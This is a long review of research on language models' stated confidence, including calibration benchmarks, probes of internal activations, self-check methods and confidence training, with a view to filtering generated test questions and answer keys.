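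The two 2023 papers conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than the alternatives, while Xiong and colleagues tested whether it was good enough to rely on, using harder questions. GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 on trivia in the first paper and 0.173 on professional law in the second.

### ConfidenceBench

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones usually reason at length before they answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested more recent models on 200 multiple-choice questions that the first author wrote without help from a language model. The questions are private so that they cannot leak into training data.

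The questions fall into four types, with 50 of each. Spatial questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Mathematics questions need several exact steps, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result. Word-lookup questions ask for a specific word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book. The "unknowable" questions include one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

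The researchers prompted each model to answer with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, the probability that the answer was correct. In the prompt, they defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered all 200 questions three times. The researchers scored refusals and unreadable replies as random answers with 25% confidence.

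The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of the model's stated confidence, so lower is better. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. It would be right a quarter of the time, with a squared error of 0.5625, and wrong the rest of the time, with a squared error of 0.0625.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
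|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
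| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875, although a model can score worse than a guesser even when it gets more answers right. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives a fairer comparison. It is the score each test-taker would get by stating its own average accuracy for every answer, which is $a(1-a)$ for accuracy $a$.

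By that standard, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than a constant score, Gemini 2.5 Pro about the same, and Sonnet 4 and Flash-Lite worse. The two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, beat their constant scores by 0.040 and 0.079, so more of Gemini's good result comes from answering more questions correctly. A model that did no better than its constant score could still rank its answers well, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their figures don't show how well each model would work as a filter.

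Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same release. Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.145 (lower is better), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Flash-Lite. However, GPT-5 Mini and Nano both did better than the full GPT-5 on low reasoning effort. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 on low effort to 0.117 on standard. It scored 0.121 on high effort, but the difference from standard is within the variation between runs.

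Newer Claude models were better calibrated than older ones, with Opus improving from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions. Flash-Lite, though also recent, was badly overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated about 25% confidence but were right far more often, presumably because some wrong options were less plausible than others. This underconfidence worsens a model's Brier score, but it isn't a problem for a test designer, because a question about a kiosk that only a passer-by could answer should fall below the confidence threshold.

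The human baseline is one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer had the lowest calibration error of any test-taker, 0.053. The reported accuracies by question type are 88%, 92%, 56% and 28%, which average 66% rather than the stated 70.5%, so at least one figure must be wrong. The top three Brier scores are too close to rank on 200 questions. Running the same questions three times measures how much a model's replies vary, but not how much scores would change with different questions.

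### Models released since

Companies rarely publish calibration results for new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The evidence on newer models therefore comes from smaller tests by outsiders.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) quizzed six models in September 2026 on reading values from images of charts and tables. The quiz had 34 questions, each in three variants.

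| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Four of the six models were underconfident on average, and GPT-5.6-Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by more than 13 points even though it had tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, so a good result on one kind of question evidently doesn't carry over to another.

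Averages like these do not measure whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and the quiz was too easy to measure this well. Sánchez also set a harder task, in which models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents. With irrelevant documents mixed in, accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. This is a serious problem for using stated confidence as a filter, but the task had only 41 questions, and some of the paper's conclusions depend on how strictly the grading program matched answers.

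Other recent tests also find that poorly calibrated estimates can still separate successes from failures. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) describes a model that estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model solved only nine conjectures, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time, but its AUROC was 0.71. It solved three of the nine conjectures to which it gave at least an 80% chance, and two of the 42 to which it gave less than 60%. A threshold of 80% would therefore have raised the success rate from 10% to 33%. These were forecasts of whether the model would succeed, so they are closer to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) than to confidence in a finished answer.

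*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that two families of reasoning models stated more confidence than their accuracy justified, and that their stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than a probe of their internal activity did. The newest models can also underestimate their ability. In a quick experiment published on 5 December 2026, *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) had models estimate their own score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, a model from a lower Claude tier. These estimates concern overall ability, so a model could underestimate its average accuracy and still be overconfident on the questions it gets wrong.

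### Changing the prompt or the answer

The confidence a model states also depends on the wording of the prompt. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured this effect in 11 models on four sets of factual questions. They reworded the prompt and calculated the standard deviation of each model's stated confidence across the wordings.

When the researchers reworded the instruction to answer the question, the model's stated confidence barely changed as long as its answer stayed the same, with an average standard deviation of 0.014. Confidence varied more, by 0.087 on average, when they reworded the request for confidence. The seven versions of that request changed the scale, replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or had the model choose from phrases such as "Highly Likely". Models with up to 32 billion parameters were the least consistent, especially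 when the phrases were in a lettered list.

A shift of 0.087 can move many items across a threshold of 0.9 if most of a model's stated confidence ratings fall between 0.8 and 1, as they did in the 2023 tests. A designer who rewords the confidence prompt should therefore choose the threshold again.

Some questions also had a much larger spread than the average. When asked which metal, named from Greek mythology, has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings of the instruction, but it stated a confidence of 1 for five of them and 0 for the other five. An even split between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so if the average standard deviation is 0.014, at most about 3% of questions can behave this way.

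Another result from Xia and colleagues is probably more important for checking answer keys. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Stated confidence differed more between groups than within them by only 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.18 to 0.28 for the self-check probability.

Stated confidence changed little even when one answer was right and the other wrong. The extra difference was 0.089 in those cases and 0.084 when both answers were right or both were wrong. For the self-check probability, the figures were 0.347 and 0.231. So stated confidence seems to depend mostly on the question, while the self-check probability seems to depend more on the answer being checked.

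However, a large difference in confidence is no use if the higher confidence is in the wrong answer. Asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters stated a confidence of 1 in "convex" and 0 in the correct answer, "concave".

A confidence score can do well on the usual measures even if it ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues showed this by simulating 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, each with ten answers. One simulated score was the chance of getting the question right, so it was the same for all ten answers. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score would also be the same for a right key and a wrong key to the same question, so using it as a filter could raise key accuracy only by favouring easy questions.

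The AUROC of real stated confidence in this study was much lower, between 0.60 and 0.66 on the four datasets, and part of that may also reflect question difficulty. Self-check probabilities had a higher AUROC, 0.70 to 0.80. The models tested were mostly open models from 2024 and 2025, and the confidence of newer models may depend more on the answer. But a high AUROC alone would not show this. Testing it requires giving the model different answers to the same question, as Xia and colleagues did.

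### Questions with several right answers

Generated questions often have more than one right answer, but the answer key lists only one. Wang and colleagues tested how the number of right answers affects a model's confidence. They built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers each. The questions came from shared templates, such as asking for a person who won a given award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without otherwise changing the question.

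Ten experts checked the facts behind the questions, and an answer counted as correct if it matched any of the right ones. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were typical:

| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Average stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Average self-check probability | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
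| Average agreement | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |

Accuracy was higher on questions with more right answers, but every measure of confidence was lower. Agreement was close to accuracy on questions with one right answer and about 26 points below it on questions with six. Stated confidence fell only slightly. It exceeded accuracy by 47 points on questions with one right answer and by 31 points on those with six, and nearly all of that reduction came from the rise in accuracy.

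As in the headache-drug example, the drop in agreement is a useful warning to someone building a test with one accepted answer per question. Stated confidence gives almost no such warning. It averages above 92% in every column, so many of these items would probably pass a threshold of 0.9.

Agreement is an imprecise way to find questions with more than one right answer. It averaged 51% on the single-answer questions, so a strict threshold would also remove many sound questions that the model could not answer. The two kinds of question are easier to tell apart with a larger model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's agreement was 15 points lower on questions with six right answers than on questions with one, compared with 6 points lower for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model knows more of the right answers and so alternates between them.

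It may take less compute to ask the model for several guesses with a probability for each, as Tian and colleagues did. With this prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's average confidence in its best guess fell from 82% on questions with one right answer to 57% on those with six, the largest drop among the 15 methods in the study. The reply also lists the competing answers, so a reviewer can check whether more than one is right.

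### Faults that these tests leave out

The only item fault described earlier that any of these studies varied on purpose is having several right answers. None of them included questions with no right option or questions with a necessary fact removed, so they don't measure whether confidence falls on such items.

ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions come closest to generated questions that omit needed information, and the stronger models stated about 25% confidence on them. But the wording of a question about the colour of a kiosk on a given day makes it obvious that nobody could work out the answer. A generated physics problem that omits an assumption usually looks like any other, and a model may fill in the assumption and answer confidently.

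The models in these tests also rated answers they had just given, whereas a model used as a filter has to rate the answer in the answer key. The results apply most directly to questions where the model's own answer matches the key.

Calibration figures depend on the recorded answers being right. In the physics audit described earlier, repairing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's measured accuracy by 26 points. If the model had stated 87% confidence throughout, it would have looked overconfident by that much on the original questions and almost perfectly calibrated on the repaired ones. Even in a calibration study, questions that experts write and curate can have this problem. Sánchez later found that two of the 41 document questions were defective. The problem is likely to be worse with generated questions, so people need to check the recorded answers before measuring a model's calibration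 on them.

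## What a stated confidence figure reflects inside the model

A model's stated confidence could be a poor guide to accuracy because the model has no internal information about whether an answer is right, or because it has that information but doesn't use it when it writes the number. A better prompt or more training could fix the second problem, but probably not the first.

### The accuracy direction and the confidence direction

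As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can often read a property of the text from these numbers by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. The set of weights is called a direction. With a good direction for detecting French, for example, the total is high for French text and low for other text.

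Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two directions in the activations of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To find the first, they had the model answer each question 50 times, with no mention of confidence, and recorded the share of right answers. They then fitted weights that predicted this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. To find the second, they asked the model to state, without answering, how confident it was that it could answer correctly, and fitted weights that predicted the stated number.

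On new questions, the accuracy direction explained 55% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, and the confidence direction explained 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. The two directions were almost unrelated. Their cosine, which would be 1 if they were the same, 0 if they were at right angles and −1 if they were opposite, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Miao and Ungar also removed from the activations the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and could still predict stated confidence almost as well as before.

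Miao and Ungar also found directions in a simpler way, by subtracting the average activations of low-scoring questions from those of high-scoring ones. The cosine between these directions depended on the prompt. It reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. This is a reason to ask for the rating and the solution in separate calls.

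They then used a technique called steering to try to make the stated number match the accuracy estimate. They asked for confidence under 11 different instructions, some urging caution, and took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence replies to the same question. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model wrote its reply raised its stated confidence, and subtracting a multiple lowered it. Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 65% without steering, and steering could move it to 23% or 99%.

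Finally, Miao and Ungar chose the amount of steering separately for each question, so that the stated confidence would match the estimate from the accuracy direction. On competition mathematics, the expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. They conclude that the models contain information about their accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect.

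A test designer could apply the threshold directly to the accuracy estimate, without steering. But fitting that estimate requires questions with known answers. The estimate also comes from activations before the model answers, so, like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), it would be the same whether the answer key is right or wrong.

### What the stated number responds to

Other work examines confidence in an answer the model has already given, which is closer to checking an answer key. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, produces its confidence figure. The model's activations at the line break right after the answer already contained the confidence information, before the prompt had asked for a rating. Swapping those activations between a high-confidence answer and a low-confidence one shifted the stated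 confidence accordingly. Preventing the model from attending to the question and answer while it wrote the number made almost no difference.

The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Such an evaluation would be useful for checking answer keys. It also suggests a limit to better prompts, since rewording the request for confidence probably won't much improve a judgement the model has already formed.

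The judgement may be more about whether to commit to an answer than whether the answer is correct, though. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model then chose whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The gap was similar for models that reason before answering and models that don't.

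Option probabilities had no such gap on average. In the four models that answered without reasoning, they also separated right from wrong answers better than confidence stated as a category did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65. After Kumaran removed what the two signals had in common, the remaining stated confidence still predicted the model's choice but predicted correctness no better than chance. A filter that already uses option probabilities would therefore gain little from adding stated confidence. In reasoning models, stated confidence was the better signal in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because the probability of one final letter captures little of a long chain of reasoning.

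Kumaran also examined the activations of Gemma 4 31B straight after it had answered a set of trivia questions. The activations predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. So the two were mostly separate in this larger model too, and its activations contained little information about correctness on these questions.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing an answer key. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the transcript with the right one, and asked for confidence again. Confidence rose in some cases and barely changed in others. In a third group, the model had been confident in the wrong answer, and its confidence dropped sharply when the right one replaced it. In those cases, a confidence filter would keep the wrong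 key and might discard the right one.

Zhao and colleagues traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers and largely the same across three datasets. Replacing the output of ten of them with a fixed average cut a Llama model's calibration error on factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018. A milder intervention left a larger calibration error of 0.063 but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The stronger intervention probably made the model's confidence more uniform, and so closer to the constant score described earlier.

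### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If a model has information about its own accuracy, training should be able to bring it out. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option. The models made their predictions before answering and were tested on topics left out of the training data.

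Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this used a prediction from a probe of the activations instead of a number the model wrote.

To find out what the models had learned to predict, Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with both accuracy and consistency, which measures how concentrated the option probabilities are. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 97%, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

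On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from a different specialty. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency.

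Yax and colleagues suggest that near the training data a model learns which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, much as an outside observer could. On an unfamiliar subject that knowledge doesn't help, and the model's confidence reflects only how settled it is on its answer. On the medical questions, predicted accuracy was far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although actual accuracy was often close to zero.

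A generated test on a new subject is likely to be in this second situation. Filtering by a trained confidence prediction would then remove questions the model answers inconsistently and keep those it consistently gets wrong. Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement has much the same effect without training. The models studied were small and answered without reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

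### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated errors are also hard for other methods to catch. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on science and trivia questions. They compared wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples with wrong answers that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs for separating each kind of error from right answers.

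| Method | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Self-check probability | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probes of two models, trained on the same dataset | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Variation among samples did not help detect repeated errors. The probes did much better, so a model's activations contain some sign of these errors. The probes may detect them partly by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

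Adding a probe of a second model's activations helped because different models rarely repeat the same errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Using a larger model helps less, because across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

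Strong associations may cause some repeated errors. Asked where Barack Obama was born, a model may answer Chicago because it associates his name with the city. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) classed an error as association-driven if the model's answer depended heavily on the name in the question, as its correct answers did. In Llama-3-8B, standard methods for detecting errors had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest. Training the model to decline questions that led to association-driven errors worked 33% of the time, compared with 82% for questions that led to other errors.

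Association-driven errors, which are hard to detect, made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular. Other errors made up 34% of answers about the most popular subjects, so about three in ten errors on those subjects were association-driven. If a filter passed association-driven errors as often as right answers and caught all other errors, it could raise answer-key accuracy from 80% to about 93% at most.

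### Training models to state better numbers

Several groups have trained models to state more accurate confidence figures, often with reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn high rewards more likely. One reward gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model states 90% confidence and −0.04 if it states 20%.

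This method's weakness is that a model learns only from the numbers it writes. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models kept giving the same few high values, a starting habit they call a confidence prior. Fewer than 5% of the models' responses stated a confidence below 0.5, so training had few chances to reward a low number. The researchers prove that training pushes a model towards or away from a value in proportion to how often the model writes it. After this training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

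To fix this, they first give the model a round of ordinary training on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a new confidence figure halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at each confidence level. All the training questions were mathematical, but the tests also covered factual and general reasoning questions.

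| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| First round only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

With both stages, AUROC rose by 0.14 on mathematics but by only about 0.06 on general questions. Calibration improved substantially on both. Reinforcement learning alone raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that AUROC stayed flat during that training.

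A smaller study shows how easily such training can fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that would otherwise be estimated from ten sampled answers, and preregistered the design and success criteria. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence for each question by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, the plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right.

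The planned experiment failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Nearly all the remaining examples had a confidence target of 95%, so the model had almost no low-confidence examples to learn from.

In an unplanned step, Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501. The successful model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%. Its accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. A probe of the original model's activations had already reached an AUROC of 0.837 without changing the model's answers. The improvement from training was also shown in only one model and one training run.

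Despite the title, the targets measured how often the model's answers were right, which requires an answer key, rather than how often they agreed. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, the target was 5%, whereas agreement would have been 100%. The model therefore learned about its accuracy on trivia, and the benefit was smaller on MMLU, where AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to express their internal confidence faithfully, and training on trivia also helped on mathematics. But a model that is confidently wrong should then report high confidence, so a faithful confidence figure would not expose an error the model makes repeatedly.

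### Whether the information carries over to new subjects

The optimistic view is that models contain usable information about whether their answers are correct, and that the right method can extract it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) supports this with probes that predicted whether a model's final answer would be right, reaching an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the model's reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes of a forecasting model reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model began reasoning.

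The pessimistic view is that these methods learn about particular kinds of question, and that only consistency carries over to other kinds. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes in one domain and tested them in another, using domains such as factual recall and mathematics, and found no stable improvement. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that the directions for correctness on different types of task were nearly perpendicular, which may explain this.

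Some confidence training transfers to new subjects. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence model on mathematics, and it remained well calibrated on factual questions and separated correct from incorrect answers competitively. *CALIBER* (2026) also improved calibration on subjects outside its training data, although rival methods sometimes had a slightly better AUROC. Neither result shows that the trained confidence can catch errors a model repeats. Tan and colleagues' probes caught some repeated errors on a different dataset, so it is too pessimistic to say that only consistency transfers. But that view fits most of the evidence on unfamiliar subjects, and a designer can't assume that a method trained elsewhere will work on a new test.

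Checking some keys in the new subject is a safer option. *Correctness Is a Direction* found that about 50 labelled examples were enough to estimate a direction, and that more added little. Its method scores a question together with a proposed answer, as a filter for keys must. It reached an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probabilities, but that is still weak for a filter. If 80% of the keys were right and the scores followed the two bell curves assumed earlier, reaching 95% key accuracy would mean keeping only about 6% of the items.

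## Experiments that accept or reject answers by confidence

AUROC summarizes how a score ranks all the answers, but a filter keeps only those above one threshold, so a few wrong answers with very high scores can make the filter unreliable. Some experiments measure this directly by taking answers that can be graded, accepting those that score above a threshold, and counting how many are accepted and how many of those are right.

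### An early method: redoing each step

*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) describes a test in which simply asking a model to check its own work failed. GPT-3.5 judged whole solutions to mathematics problems and accepted 98% of them on a grade-school set and all of them on a competition set, whether they were right or wrong.

Miao and colleagues had the model redo each step instead. The model describes what the step is for, picks out the earlier lines it depends on, and redoes the step from those lines without seeing the original. A separate call then compares the two versions. In one solution, a step turned the equation 6x = x² + y² into a circle of radius 3/2. The redone step correctly gave a radius of 3, which exposed the error.

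A solution starts with a confidence score of 1. One step that the new version contradicts lowers the score to 0.54, and one that it neither supports nor contradicts lowers it to 0.85. Raising the threshold on this score increased the share of accepted solutions that were right from 67.5% to 76.5% on the grade-school problems, from 59.4% to 82.2% on MathQA, a multiple-choice set, and from 34.6% to 50.8% on MATH, the competition set. Right solutions passed the strictest filter about 1.6, 3.2 and 2.0 times as often as wrong ones, respectively. The filter helped on all three sets, but nearly half of the MATH solutions it accepted were still wrong.

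### A self-check compared with the model's own probabilities

A self-check takes an extra call to the model, so it should beat any score available without one. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the self-check probability with two such scores in five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

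LL-SUM and LL-AVG both use the probabilities of the tokens in each option's full text. LL-SUM multiplies them, so long options tend to score lower. LL-AVG takes their geometric mean, which corrects for length. Each method then rescales the results to add up to one across the options, and the model's answer is the option with the highest share. Suppose one option has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the only other option has four tokens with a probability of 0.25 each. LL-AVG gives the first option a confidence of 0.67, and LL-SUM gives it 0.94.

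Phalod took the answer that LL-AVG picked and asked the same model whether that answer was true or false. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: self-check | ARC: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
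| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On the science questions, the self-check worked much better than LL-AVG for the two Qwen models and Phi-2. It hardly helped TinyLlama and made DeepSeek slightly worse. Those two models got only about 28% of the questions right, barely better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to check their answers against.

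The self-check was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are common misconceptions. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 is worse than chance, so a filter using its self-check would tend to discard right answers before wrong ones. The prompt's wording also mattered more on TruthfulQA. When Phalod used a second prompt that presented the task as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.620. On the science questions, changing the prompt moved no model's AUROC by more than 0.026.

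This pattern would make sense if a model can catch its slips but not its false beliefs. Phalod does not claim this, because the two sets of questions differ in many other ways.

The comparison with LL-SUM weakens the case for a separate check. LL-AVG was close to chance on the science questions, so it was easy to beat there. LL-SUM needs no second call to the model, yet it had a higher AUROC than the self-check for all five models on TruthfulQA. On the science questions, the two were closer in practice than their AUROCs suggest. With at most 20% errors allowed, Qwen-7B kept 66.6% of its answers using the self-check and 67.9% using LL-SUM. At a 10% limit, it kept more answers with the self-check on the science questions (46.3% compared with 33.4%) but fewer on TruthfulQA (0.3% compared with 11.8%).

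LL-SUM picks its own answers, so it and the self-check were not scoring the same set of answers. For Phi-2 on the science questions, the self-check ranked answers better, but LL-SUM left fewer errors when each kept 80% of answers (32.7% compared with 38.7%). This is most likely because LL-SUM picked the right option more often to begin with. Phalod did not run the self-check on the answers LL-SUM picked, so it is unclear how much a second call would add to the better of the two scores that don't need one.

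### A well-calibrated score with no usable threshold

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, by Alves and Vermeersch of the consulting company Egen AI, compares a wider range of scores on answers from one small model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. The model answered 10,705 questions and got 81% right. TruthfulQA supplied 164 of the questions, and the rest came from SQuAD, in which the answer is a phrase in an accompanying passage.

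The stated confidence was a probability the model wrote in the same reply as its answer. In a separate judging call, the model saw the question and answer again, wrote a short reason and then gave a probability. Token probability was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Laya is a separate small model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question without writing text.

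Alves and Vermeersch also trained two kinds of score on about 75,000 graded answers. The first comes from classifiers that use only the text of the passage, question and answer, so they work with any commercial model. The second, which they call a confidence score head, is a linear probe on Gemma's activations after the answer. The last three columns of the table show the largest share of answers that could be kept using each score while reaching a given accuracy. The table includes the text classifier with the largest share at 95% accuracy.

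| Score | AUROC | ECE | Kept at 90% accuracy | Kept at 95% | Kept at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate judging call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
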